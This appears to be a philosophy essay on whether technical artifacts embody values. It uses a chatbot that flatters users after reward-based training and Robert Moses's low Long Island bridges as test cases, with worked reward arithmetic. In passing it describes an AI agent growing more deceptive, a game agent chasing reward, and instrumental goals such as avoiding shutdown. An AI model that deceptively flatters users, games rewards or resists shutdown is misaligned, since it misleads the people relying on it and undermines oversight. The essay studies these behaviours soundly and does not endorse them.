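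The results with prompts support a weaker conclusion than the others. Without the prompt, the same weights rank the options differently, so the moral values belong at most to the model and the prompt together. A conscience that remains part of the agent is more plausibly embodied in it.

In all these cases people put the values there on purpose. Swoboda and Lauwaert take no position on whether a value must be intended to be embodied, though they think intention strengthens the case that it is. Intention may do so as evidence, since an agent's fair choices are less likely to be a fluke if engineers built a mechanism to make it fair. But wide-ranging tests can also rule out flukes, and after such tests an unplanned ranking should count as much as a planned one.

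The results include a possible example. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the agent with a conscience became more deceptive because its moral training data did not clearly mark white lies and lies of omission as immoral, though they had no access to the data that would settle this. If they are right, the people who tried to give the agent a conscience accidentally gave it a ranking that favours some lies. Anyone who credits this agent with avoiding harm should also attribute deception to it.

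Requiring a moral representation makes it harder to classify other disvalues that no designer chose. In one of the games, an agent that learned only from rewards will shoot the villain because his death counts as an achievement. It ranks the achievement above the man's life, yet Swoboda and Lauwaert describe such agents as having no moral values. The flattering chatbot may be similar. It prefers agreeable answers because training rewarded them, and honesty may play no part in the choice.

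Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about honesty. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that when developers train models on culturally specific texts, the assumptions in those texts become part of what the models represent, "whether intended or not". So a model can acquire moral representations that no designer intended. But a model could have a concept of honesty without using it to choose its replies. To find out whether a chatbot uses the concept this way, researchers would have to study its internal workings as well as its answers.

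The requirement also has the odd consequence that a chatbot that represents honesty and flatters anyway would embody a disvalue, while a cruder chatbot that flatters just as often would not. We judge people this way, since a liar must believe that what he says is false, but the distinction makes no difference to the user with the bad business plan, who loses her savings in both cases.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more sceptical about machine values in general, arguing that current AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values, because they lack an intrinsic value system that would let them meaningfully choose their own goals. This may be true, but something without goals of its own can still embody a value, as a dike can embody safety. On Swoboda and Lauwaert's account, an acquired preference could be enough if it ranks the options and the system represents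 what is morally at stake.

### The co-production critique

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject the idea that values are in artifacts at all. They define a value as something that a person or group regards as important, and stress that people keep reinterpreting their values. Respect for persons, for instance, came to require informed consent in medical experiments only in the 1970s. In their view, technology and society produce each other, which scholars call co-production, so engineers cannot insert values into a program as if they were fixed things. They think people attribute values to a system because of its effects in a social setting.

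Johnson and Verdicchio's best example is an online advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, which Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied. The advertisement was gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The social network auctioned the chance to show advertisements, and young women cost more to reach because companies with products to sell valued them as customers. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias was not in the code, because the auction, the bidders and ideas about gender also helped produce it. The case also illustrates their worry that affordance accounts pay too much attention to users. The users here are the recruiters who buy advertisements, but the women who never see the advertisements may have stronger grounds for complaint.

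They also say Klenk is wrong to place affordances in the artifact, because affordances are relations between an artifact and a user. This objection seems less serious. A glass's fragility also involves a relation, to hammers and hard floors, but it is still a property of the glass.

Johnson and Verdicchio's other examples are harder for van de Poel to answer. Israel's Iron Dome, an anti-missile system, is supposed to protect Israeli lives. They ask whether it would lose the value of protecting lives if Hamas found a tactic that got its rockets through, even though nobody had changed the system. Van de Poel could answer that it still embodies the value as long as it works under normal circumstances, but at some point the new tactic would become normal. Klenk can simply say that the affordance changed with the conditions. Johnson and Verdicchio add that some people see the Iron Dome as a defence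 and others as a tool of hegemony. These people attribute conflicting values to it, but some of them may be mistaken if a value is something there is reason to care about.

As with Pitt, much of the conclusion follows from the definition. If a value is whatever people regard as important, we should not expect to find one in a file of numbers. Yet Johnson and Verdicchio also say that people have reasons for attributing values to artifacts, and that the artifacts' own characteristics lead them to do so, which is fairly close to Klenk's view.

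Their advice to look at the whole system is sound, but how much of an outcome comes from the artifact differs from case to case. One way to find out is to keep the artifact the same and change its surroundings. If advertisers stopped paying extra to reach young women, the same code would probably show the job advertisement to men and women more evenly. The flattering chatbot would still flatter an entirely new set of users. Raters and users may have helped produce that tendency, but after training it is in the weights. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned racist language from Twitter users in less than a day, started out more like the advertising system and ended up more like the flattering chatbot. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the racism was not in the original code, but Tay could repeat what it had learned to people who had taught it nothing.

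### One chatbot under each account

The accounts give different answers when applied to the flattering chatbot in three situations. At its release, nobody at the company wants the flattery. Then a companionship company copies the model because it flatters. Later, users of the original learn to discount its praise, so it no longer misleads them even though its replies have not changed. The table shows whether the chatbot embodies the disvalue of deceptive flattery in each case.

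| Account | Flattery unwanted | Copied for its flattery | Users discount the praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | No | No | No |
| Van de Poel | No, though it fails to embody honesty | Yes, but only the copy | No |
| Klenk | Yes, if being misled counts as an affordance | Yes, on the same condition | Hardly |
| Tollon | Yes, especially for users who crave approval | Yes, to a similar degree | Hardly |
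| Swoboda and Lauwaert | Yes, if it represents honesty and still ranks praise higher | Yes, on the same condition and with more confidence | Yes, on the same condition |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | Not in the model; people may attribute it to the whole system | A new system, to which people may attribute other values | People may stop attributing it |

Klenk's account, unlike van de Poel's, implies that the copy is no worse than the original unless the copy's users are easier to mislead, as they may well be on a companionship app.

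Klenk's account and Swoboda and Lauwaert's ranking account differ about users who discount the chatbot's praise. The disvalue has nearly disappeared on Klenk's account, because the chatbot no longer gives these users a false picture of their work, whereas nothing has changed on the ranking account, because the chatbot still ranks the agreeable answer higher. Both verdicts have some merit, since the experienced users are safe but a newcomer who takes the praise at face value will be misled. Klenk can handle this by specifying the group, so that the chatbot embodies the disvalue only for newcomers. A company deciding whether to retrain the model would learn more from the ranking, since it shows what the chatbot will do when the next newcomer arrives.

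Neither account explains why answering questions might be the chatbot's purpose and flattery a side effect. Both tendencies affect users, and both may reflect how the model ranks its possible replies. Van de Poel can distinguish them by asking what the designers wanted. A definition that leaves out the designers' intentions needs another source of purpose, such as selection, to keep the distinction.

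## Whether training can stand in for a designer

A thing can have a purpose that no designer gave it. The human heart, for example, is for pumping blood, and the noise it makes is a side effect. The usual explanation is that natural selection kept hearts because they pumped blood rather than for their noise. If selection can give a heart a purpose, perhaps training can give one to a chatbot's dispositions.

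This suggests a position between van de Poel's and Klenk's. It keeps van de Poel's interest in an artifact's history, but asks what training kept instead of what a designer wanted. Modelled on his definition, it reads:

A trained model embodies value V if it is conducive to V because training selected for a disposition that serves V.

The same holds for disvalues. If training rewarded a chatbot for flattering people, the chatbot embodies flattery, even if this dismays everyone at the company. If the flattery merely accompanied something else that training rewarded, it is a side effect.

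### Functions without designers

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan's 1984 version concerns things that descend from earlier things of the same kind. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and reproduce, which makes pumping their function. A heart too damaged to pump still has this function, which is why we can call it defective. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, sums up the view as "functions are selected effects".

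Wright's version seems to count too many things as functions. Christopher Boorse objected with the case of a leaking gas hose whose fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function. Similarly, a chatbot's boasts about its accuracy could persuade testers to skip the tests that would have led them to remove the boasting. The boasting would then persist because of its effect, but no process of selection or learning would have kept it for that effect.

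Nicholas Shea deals with such cases by listing the processes that create functions instead of seeking one general theory. He includes natural selection and learning from feedback, since both produce complex systems that achieve results reliably. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) applies this idea to neural networks. Training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. For example, AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, may develop an internal pattern that responds to pandas. Training tends to preserve the weights behind this pattern because they lead to the right label, so on this view their function is to produce that label.

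Butlin separates functions from goals. A heart has a function but pursues no goal. On his account, a system has goals only if its learning is sensitive to how its outputs affect what happens next. A program learning a video game can discover that a move that scores nothing now leads to points later. A model learning to predict the next word can't make this kind of discovery, because its predictions in training don't affect what it reads next. So a chatbot's disposition to flatter could have a function even if the chatbot has no goals. Butlin also argues that a system that has stopped learning can still be an agent, because its outputs still result from its past learning. By the same reasoning, a released chatbot keeps the functions it got from training.

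Other philosophers have used selected functions to explain how a language model's words could be about the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the words can have meaning independently of how people interpret them. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they seem to accept that predicting the next word concerns only relations between words. But fine-tuning on people's feedback about whether answers are true may give the model a function that involves the facts. This matters for honesty and deception, which depend on how words relate to facts and beliefs. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* finds it odd to rest a claim about meaning on a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning. Yet even a brief stage of training can determine which dispositions survive.

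These philosophers write about meaning and agency, so applying their idea to embodied values extends it. Labelling pandas, for example, is a function but hardly a moral value. For a model to embody a value, its function must also serve something there is reason to care about or oppose.

### Small balls that happen to be green

Training changes many tendencies at once, and some of them may not have contributed to the reward. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) illustrates a similar point about evolution with a toy that Sober first used in 1984. The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls, and several disks with holes that are smaller in the lower disks. When a child shakes the toy, only the green balls reach the bottom, because they are small. Their colour makes no difference.

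In biology, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if organisms with it do better on average, whatever the reason (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*). In Sober's example, a toy lets only small balls fall through its holes, and the small balls are all green, so there is selection of green balls but selection for small ones. If a gene has one useful effect and one harmful one, selection for the useful effect will spread both. A harmful gene can also spread because it sits next to a useful one on a chromosome, which biologists call hitchhiking.

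In training, reward plays the role that reproduction plays in natural selection. Suppose raters reward detailed answers, and most of the detailed answers come from texts by British writers. The chatbot's answers become more detailed, and it also starts using British spelling. There was selection for detail but only selection of the spelling, because a detailed answer in American spelling would have scored just as well. So the chatbot may embody thoroughness, but its spelling is a side effect.

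### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, users show a chatbot their essays and say they are pleased with them. Raters then compare pairs of equally accurate replies. In each pair, one reply agrees with the user and focuses on the essay's real strengths, while the other disagrees and focuses on its real weaknesses. Raters choose the agreeing reply in 60% of the pairs.

The formula given earlier for reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model, makes the gap between two scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply:

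reward gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

Developers then train the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting version. Let q be the probability of the agreeing reply before this training and p the probability afterwards. With two possible replies, the aim is to choose p so as to maximise:

0.405 × p − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The bracket measures how far the chatbot has moved, and β sets the price of moving. At the best value of p, a small further change gains as much reward as it costs in penalty, which gives:

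new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(0.405/β)

For any number of replies, the best probability for each one is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). Raters preferred agreement three times in five, but if the chatbot starts with even odds of agreeing and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, which means it agrees about 98% of the time.

The result depends heavily on β. If β were 1, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, the same as the raters' split. The result also depends on the starting model. When β is 0.1, a chatbot that began at 9 to 1 against agreeing would end up at about 6 to 1 in favour. A reply the starting model could never produce would still have a probability of zero. The example also assumes that the reward model learned the raters' preference exactly, that the reward gap is the same for every essay, and that training finds the best possible balance. Real training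 meets these conditions only roughly, if at all.

The agreement appears to be embodied even though no rater or developer decided that the chatbot should agree nearly every time. This depends on training having strengthened agreement because it earned reward, which the arithmetic cannot establish. Suppose the agreeing replies were also warmer, and raters cared only about warmth. They would still choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, and the odds would still be 58 to 1. Training would then have selected for warmth, and agreement would have been carried along with it, like the green paint on the small balls.

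### What earned the reward?

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argue that if two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot select for one and not the other. Sober replies that one of the traits may still be the cause of the organism's success. If someone gets tipsy on whisky with ice, we can find out which ingredient did it by serving the whisky neat and then iced water. Similarly, biologists can disable one of two genes that always occur together and see whether the organism does worse.

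Developers can do much the same with replies. They could write warm replies that disagree and cool replies that agree, and ask raters to choose. If raters have no preference between agreeing and disagreeing replies of equal warmth, they did not like the replies for agreeing. Matching the replies for accuracy ruled out accuracy as an explanation in the same way. Developers would also need to control for length, politeness and confidence, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

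Testing the raters isn't enough, because the chatbot learns from the reward model's scores and not directly from the raters' choices. A reward model may learn to treat agreement as a sign of warmth, even though the raters cared only about warmth. Agreement itself then raises the chatbot's score, so training selects for it. Similarly, a frog will snap at a pellet because it snaps at small dark moving things, which were usually flies in the places where frogs evolved. A reward model is easier to test than the frog's evolutionary history, because developers can give it altered replies and see how the scores change.

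It is also unclear how to describe what training selected for. Artiga discusses Goode and Griffiths's argument about the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. A heavy coat that wasn't warm would not have spread, while a warm coat that wasn't heavy would have, so there was selection for warmth. But a warm coat that didn't help bears reproduce would not have spread either. The same test then seems to show selection for helping bears reproduce and not for warmth, which is absurd. Goode and Griffiths conclude that the two explanations are at different levels and don't compete. Artiga rejects their reason because a coat can be warm without helping the bear, so a test could separate those properties, whereas no test could separate being red from being coloured. He thinks choosing between such descriptions remains a problem.

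The same argument would show that every disposition of a chatbot was selected for earning reward, which does not help decide which values it embodies. With flattery, whether the selected disposition is objectionable also depends on how it is described. Agreeing with a user is often harmless, and flattery is bad because it misleads her. In the worked example, the replies were equally accurate, so training selected for agreement, not for false praise. If the chatbot later praises terrible essays, the deception may be an extension of the rewarded agreement, even though nobody rewarded the deception itself.

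In other cases the deception itself could earn the reward. A rater who submits her own essay may choose the reply that calls it brilliant because she believes it. Developers could test this by telling raters how good their essays really are and seeing whether they still prefer the praise. If the preference disappears, false belief was part of the cause, and the chatbot embodies a disvalue even on a strict reading of the definition. If it remains, the raters may simply like kind words, so showing that training rewarded flattery isn't enough to show that it rewarded deception.

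### One model and no population

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas gradient descent makes small adjustments to the weights of a single model. Butlin admits that the analogy isn't perfect, but he thinks it holds where it matters, because feedback from the environment determines both which traits a population keeps and which combinations of weights a system keeps.

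Other comparisons suggest the same conclusion. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens gradient descent to selection among the varied patterns in a network's random starting weights. The comparison is suggestive, but those patterns don't reproduce, and training changes them as well as sorting them. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as cumulative selection on a model's weights, though not as natural selection. One objection is that variation under selection should be random, whereas the slope of the loss steers the changes in training. The paper replies that allowing a biased search does little harm.

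The lack of a population seems a weak reason to deny that training selects, and the best argument for this is mathematical. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) analyses a way of training that makes random changes to a network's weights and uses the loss to decide whether to accept them. This trial and error needs only one copy of the network, and it can have the same results as gradient descent with some noise added.

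A more serious difference is that a heart's function comes from what earlier hearts did, while gradient descent calculates what a small change to the weights would do and then makes it. In a single training step, the change is made without having succeeded before. But a disposition that survives thousands of steps has produced outputs along the way, and it survives partly because they did well. The comparison with hearts is even closer in reinforcement learning, where the rewards go to replies the chatbot has actually written. A disposition can therefore persist because of its effects, whether or not we call the process evolution.

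The account also handles copies better than van de Poel's does. When a companionship company copies a flattering chatbot, the copy's disposition descends from the one that training rewarded, so both models embody the same disvalue. An exact duplicate that arose by chance would have no such history, so on this account it would not embody the disvalue. Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by accident in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. That may be right about agency, but the parallel claim about safety is harder to accept. An embankment that engineers built to carry a road keeps out the sea as well as an identical dike, yet neither selection nor design gave it that function. An account that replaces intention with selection still makes value depend on history, so Klenk's doubts about that dependence still apply.

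### Is choosing the reward already a design decision?

Defenders of the design-intention condition may suspect that an appeal to selection still relies on a designer. Somebody decided, for a purpose, to reward what raters liked.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini raise a similar point about Sober's toy. A cook sieving flour wants the smallest particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the largest, so what a sieve selects for seems to depend on what its user has in mind. Sober agrees that the "name of the game" in his toy is a matter of stipulation, since one can say that the aim is to reach the bottom or to stay at the top. But the toy sorts by size and not by colour, whatever anyone has in mind.

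Developers decide what training rewards, but they don't necessarily intend all the behavior that earns a reward. If a teacher gives longer essays higher marks because she wants thorough work, she will soon receive a lot of padding. Her rule selects for padding even though she didn't intend it to, and we can find out what it selects for without asking what she intended.

If she notices the padding and keeps the rule because long essays impress the parents, she intends the padding too, or nearly does. The intention account and the selection account therefore tend to agree when developers know what their reward favours and want the result, but disagree when developers don't know, as often happens when thousands of small preferences determine the reward.

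Butlin adds that learning processes themselves come from natural selection or from design. A company sets up training to get a helpful chatbot, so a defender of van de Poel could call the flattery a malfunction of the training process and therefore a side effect. The flattery does seem to be a malfunction of training, but that need not make it a side effect. A sieve with holes of the wrong size fails the gravel merchant who bought it, but it still selects for stones of that size. Similarly, training can fail at its own purpose and still give the chatbot a disposition with a function of its own.

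This also helps when the designer is hard to identify because the people behind a chatbot want different things. We don't need to decide whose intention counts, because we can ask which features of the replies raised the score. People still matter, since they chose the reward and supplied the ratings, but none of them needs to have wanted the result.

### By-products that are just as stable

Suppose raters reward brief answers about medicines, and the briefest answers in training happen to leave out warnings about alcohol. The chatbot learns both to be brief and to omit the warnings. The omissions may be as regular as the brevity, and far more important to a patient who takes a sedative with wine. Yet by the selection account they are a side effect of selecting for brevity, so the chatbot does not embody a disregard for safety.

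The distinction between selection for and selection of does matter to an engineer who wants to repair a chatbot. If the developers keep rewarding brevity, brevity will tend to return whenever they retrain the model. But they might get rid of the omissions without changing the reward, by adding brief answers that contain the warnings. Flattery that earns reward in its own right is harder to remove this way, because training with the same reward will tend to bring it back. The patient has the same reason to object whether training selected for the behavior or only produced it as a side effect.

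Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, offers a different way to sort tendencies that nobody chose. He considers instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which help an AI system reach other ends. Like Aristotle, he holds that an artifact's ends come from outside it, and for AI systems he includes training and deployment among their sources. Once people impose an end, certain means become necessary to it. A bed must be stable and roughly flat for anyone to sleep on it, though wood has no tendency of its own to be either. Similarly, a system that has to carry out long tasks where resources are scarce may need to acquire resources even if nobody told it to, and Fourie treats such tendencies as structural.

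Other tendencies are accidental. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market to buy vegetables and meets someone who owes him money. Each had his own reason for going, and neither planned the meeting. An AI system's training data, its users' requests and its surroundings can also combine in ways nobody foresaw. Fourie thinks developers cannot remove all such tendencies as they would bugs, so they should expect both kinds in complex artifacts and manage them, for example by shortening the period over which a system plans.

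His distinction doesn't match the one between selection for and selection of. A system may need resources to do its job even if training never rewarded it for acquiring any. That tendency would be structural without being selected for. Conversely, training could select for agreement because a company happened to recruit raters who love it. His argument is conceptual, and he acknowledges that empirical evidence about instrumental goals is limited. Strict necessity is probably rare, since most ends can be reached in several ways.

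Even so, the idea of a structural tendency exposes a weakness in the selection account. If there are brief answers that include the warnings, the omissions are an accident of the training data. But suppose the developers penalise any answer of more than ten words, and no accurate answer with a warning is that short. The chatbot then cannot be brief without omitting the warnings. The whisky-and-ice test fails here because it requires a brief answer with a warning, and nobody can write one. It seems arbitrary to say that this chatbot embodies brevity and that the missing warnings are only a side effect. A defender of the selection account could extend it to cover whatever the rewarded disposition requires. The chatbot would then embody the omissions under the ten-word limit, but not if they came from a quirk in the data, though it would give patients the same advice in both cases.

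## Winner's low bridges as a test case

Van de Poel's definition and the selection account both make an artifact's values depend on how it came to be the way it is. The low bridges on Long Island, the most famous example in the philosophy of technology, are a good test of this idea because anyone can measure their height, but historians disagree about why they are low.

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, revised from a 1980 essay) describes some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, was responsible for them. According to Winner, a political theorist, Moses chose specifications that would discourage buses. White car owners could drive to Jones Beach, his celebrated public park, but poor and Black New Yorkers mostly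 relied on public transport, and buses twelve feet tall could not get under the bridges. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner concludes that many of Moses's structures embody a systematic social inequality, which continued to shape the city long after he and his allies were gone.

In another of Winner's examples, the buyer had the intention. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the factory gave them up after three years. But unskilled workers could run them, which let McCormick get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. The machines' inventors need not have cared about unions. McCormick was in much the same position as a companionship company that copies a chatbot because it flatters, and van de Poel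 could count McCormick's plan for the machines as a redesign.

### Neglect and the tomato harvester

Winner admits that these stories sound almost conspiratorial, and he adds others in which nobody meant any harm. During the 1970s, disabled Americans organised and pointed out how buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing fixtures shut many of them out of public life. Winner attributes this mostly to long neglect. He says that once the public noticed the problem, it was clear that justice required a remedy, and designers rebuilt many kinds of artifacts.

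By van de Poel's definition, if an architect never thought about wheelchairs, the steps in front of a town hall fail to embody accessibility but do not embody exclusion. Van de Poel could still say that the town must replace them. But people who cannot get into the building have an objection to the steps themselves, and they can make it without knowing anything about the architect.

The tomato harvester is a more complicated case. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s onwards. It cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit in a single pass along each row, whereas pickers went through the fields three or four times. Because the machine handles tomatoes roughly, researchers also bred harder varieties, which Winner says are less tasty. The harvester saved about five to seven dollars per ton, but it cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on large farms.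 The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although production rose substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Lawyers for a group of farm workers and others sued, arguing that the university was spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university denied this and said the argument would rule out all research with any practical use. William Friedland and Amy Barton studied the controversy and concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner accepts this, but he still calls the harvester an embodiment of a social order that rewards some people and punishes others. Agricultural research had favoured large businesses for decades, so he thinks the outcome was biased towards them before anybody designed the machine. He writes that such cases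 "transcend the simple categories 'intended' and 'unintended' altogether".

Taken literally, this is wrong, because if the developers did not want to concentrate farming, the concentration was unintended. Winner is more persuasive if he means that "unintended" makes the result sound like an accident, when the same research system kept producing results that favoured the same people. Something similar may be true of a training process that repeatedly produces flattering chatbots. But a biased process can produce an artifact that does not embody the bias, so we still have to examine the harvester itself.

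The loss of small farms seems to have depended a good deal on the circumstances in which the harvester was used. If small growers had been able to share harvesters through a cooperative, more of them might have stayed in business with the same machine. The loss of picking jobs is harder to separate from the harvester, since one pass by machine needs fewer workers than several passes by hand, whoever owns the farm. This loss is also harder to call unintended, because the developers presumably wanted to save labour, and whether that means they wanted to eliminate jobs depends on how we describe their aim. The steps are a simpler example, because they keep a wheelchair user out regardless of who owns the building.

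### What the story about Moses rests on

Winner took the story of the bridges from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro reports that Moses told an engineer, Sidney Shapiro, to build the bridges too low for buses. Shapiro was close to Moses and became chief engineer and general manager of the Long Island State Park Commission. Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* reproduces much of a *Washington Post* fact check by Glenn Kessler. It notes that Shapiro gave Caro 100 hours of interviews on the condition that Caro use none of the material while Shapiro was alive. Shapiro died in 1972, and Caro's endnotes list him as the only source for the order.

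The sociologist Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), finds that the story rests on two conversations, one with Shapiro and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Koppelman told Caro that he noticed a low bridge while driving on a parkway, bought a yardstick, and measured the next bridge at eleven feet at the curb. He said he knew at once what Moses had done, but he was inferring the motive from the height. Shapiro is therefore the only witness to the motive, and he was speaking decades after the event.

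An engineer who worked for Moses was in a good position to know, but he could also have misremembered or had his own reasons for telling the story. Barkan, in *Robert Moses and Racism*, argues that proving racial animus behind Moses's planning decisions would require documents, and asks where they are. Their absence is weaker evidence against racial animus than it may seem, since an official who wanted to keep Black visitors off a public beach might prefer not to put that in writing.

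### Joerges, and Woolgar and Cooper

Joerges offers several innocent explanations for the low bridges. American parkways routinely excluded trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, a practice that went back to nineteenth-century carriage drives. The only exception he knows of from the period is the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses after a long dispute. Moses could hardly have allowed buses even if he had wanted to, so there was little reason to pay for higher bridges. He also had each bridge fitted individually to the landscape. Black visitors could reach the beach by other routes, because a railway had served Long Island since 1877 and ordinary roads ran alongside the parkways. Joerges thinks many things kept them away, and he cites a 1951 report in which Moses himself complained that the 80-cent fare was driving low-income families to crowded Coney Island.

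His best argument is that the ban on buses made the low bridges pointless, but Shapiro's story included the ban. In an interview quoted in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever*, Robert Caro recalled that Shapiro told him about legislation to keep buses off the parkways, then remarked that legislation can always be changed. On this version, the bridges were a precaution in case a later government repealed the ban. This answer also depends on Shapiro's word.

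The argument about other routes is stronger against people who repeated the story than against Caro. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes Caro's claim that buses had to use local roads, which made the trips "discouragingly long and arduous". He did not claim the beach was impossible to reach. Joerges shows how the story changed as academics repeated it, until one version made the parkways the only way to the beaches.

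Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied in the same issue of the journal with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999). They included a bus timetable, which they had considered publishing on its own as the shortest refutation in print. A timetable can show where buses run but not why somebody built a bridge low, and Woolgar and Cooper did not think it settled the matter. They warned against siding with Joerges as if anyone had established what Moses intended. They saw the story as an urban legend that people would keep retelling in new forms, and artifacts as ambivalent.

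Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, answers that he never meant to give a definitive account of what happened and that Moses's intentions play no significant role in his argument. He wanted teachers to take more care with parables, and he doubts that any artifact has the power Winner attributes to it. He also points out that this story, unlike an urban legend, has a known author and traceable documents. His modesty about the facts is hard to reconcile with the abstract of his original article, which calls the story "counterfactual". But Woolgar and Cooper go too far in the other direction if they think the factual question can never be answered, because a letter from Moses to Shapiro could still turn up and come close to answering it.

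### Measuring the bridges

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had long doubted the story. History News Network's *Fact Check* reports that in 2017 he compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. The Southern State bridges were substantially lower, and he concluded that Shapiro had been right. According to NYC Urbanism, his eastbound measurements averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. He told Newsday, in *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*, that the Southern State clearances were usually a foot or more lower than those on the other parkways.

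Moses took the Westchester County parkways, north of the city, as his model. They also banned commercial traffic and had low bridges. If Moses had only followed the usual practice, his bridges should have been about as high as the ones there, so the measurements count against the claim that he did.

It is less clear that the difference mattered to buses. Peter Shulman, a historian who doubts the story, told the *Post* that buses today seem to be about 118 inches tall, though he did not know how tall they were in the 1920s. The greatest clearance Campanella cited was 123.2 inches, on the Saw Mill Parkway. Using these figures:

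- A bus 118 inches tall would have about 5 inches to spare at 123.2 inches, but would be about 10 inches too tall for the Southern State average.
- A bus 144 inches tall, the height Winner gives, would be too tall for both, by about 21 inches on the Saw Mill and 36 on the Southern State.

Shulman adds that the safe clearance is lower than the measured one, so even the shorter bus might not have been able to use the Saw Mill. The extra foot mattered only if buses in the 1920s were tall enough to hit Moses's bridges but short enough to pass safely under the Westchester ones. If they were twelve feet tall, the Westchester design would already have stopped them, and Moses had no need to build lower. Koppelman's bridge, at eleven feet, would also have stopped a twelve-foot bus, but not a bus of the height Shulman mentions.

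One impassable bridge is enough to block a bus route, so the four bridges under eight feet matter more than the average height. A planner who wanted to keep buses out would have needed only a few very low bridges. Moses built many low bridges, which fits a general policy of exclusion but fits a general policy of saving money at least as well. The historian Kenneth Jackson told the *Post* that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, attributed their height to cost. This too is one man's recollection, reported second-hand.

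Campanella's figures make Shapiro's story more credible, since they rule out one of the main innocent explanations. But they don't show whether Moses lowered his bridges to keep people out or to save money. Kessler seems right to conclude that the question cannot easily be resolved. Philosophers can still use the example without resolving it, by stipulating the history.

### The same bridge with three histories

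A hypothetical parkway bridge on the direct route to a public beach has a clearance of nine feet. The local buses are all ten feet tall, so they can't pass under it, though no law keeps them off the road. The families who depend on the buses are mostly poor and Black. The bridge might have come about in any of the following ways.

**Racist design.** The parks commissioner chooses nine feet to keep Black families away from the beach.

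**Cost saving.** The commissioner chooses nine feet because a higher bridge would cost more. An engineer warns him that buses will not fit and that families without cars will lose their route to the beach. He regrets this but goes ahead.

**Oversight.** The engineer copies the clearance from an old drawing of a carriage road, and buses never cross his mind.

The table shows whether the bridge embodies the disvalue of unfair exclusion on each account.

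| Account | Racist design | Cost saving | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | No | No | No |
| Van de Poel | Yes | No, though it fails to embody fair access | No, though it fails to embody fair access |
| Klenk | Yes, if blocking people counts as an affordance | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Tollon | Yes, perhaps to a higher degree | Yes | Yes |
| Swoboda and Lauwaert | No, since a bridge doesn't rank options | No | No |
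| Selection account, extended to deliberate choices | Yes | No, because the low price was what counted | No |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | Not in the bridge; people may attribute it to the whole arrangement | The same | The same |

Van de Poel's definition separates the racist bridge from the other two. We can test for the difference between the commissioners by offering each of them a higher bridge at the same price. The one who wanted to save money would accept, and the racist would refuse. The difference also helps predict what they are likely to do next. If somebody raised the bridge, the racist commissioner would look for another way to keep Black families out, perhaps by refusing permits to their buses. But the test distinguishes the commissioners' motives, not the effects of their bridges, because the families on the bus have to turn back in all three cases.

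The cost-saving history is the hardest case for his definition. The commissioner builds the low bridge knowing that it will keep buses out. Exclusion is neither his aim nor a means of saving money, so he has not designed for it in the ordinary sense. By the definition, his bridge therefore embodies no more exclusion than that of an engineer who copied a drawing without thinking about buses. This may seem odd, but a known effect is not always an intended one. A surgeon knows that an operation will leave a scar, but she does not operate in order to scar the patient. The commissioner's knowledge does affect how much we should blame him, just as any carelessness affects how much we should blame the engineer.

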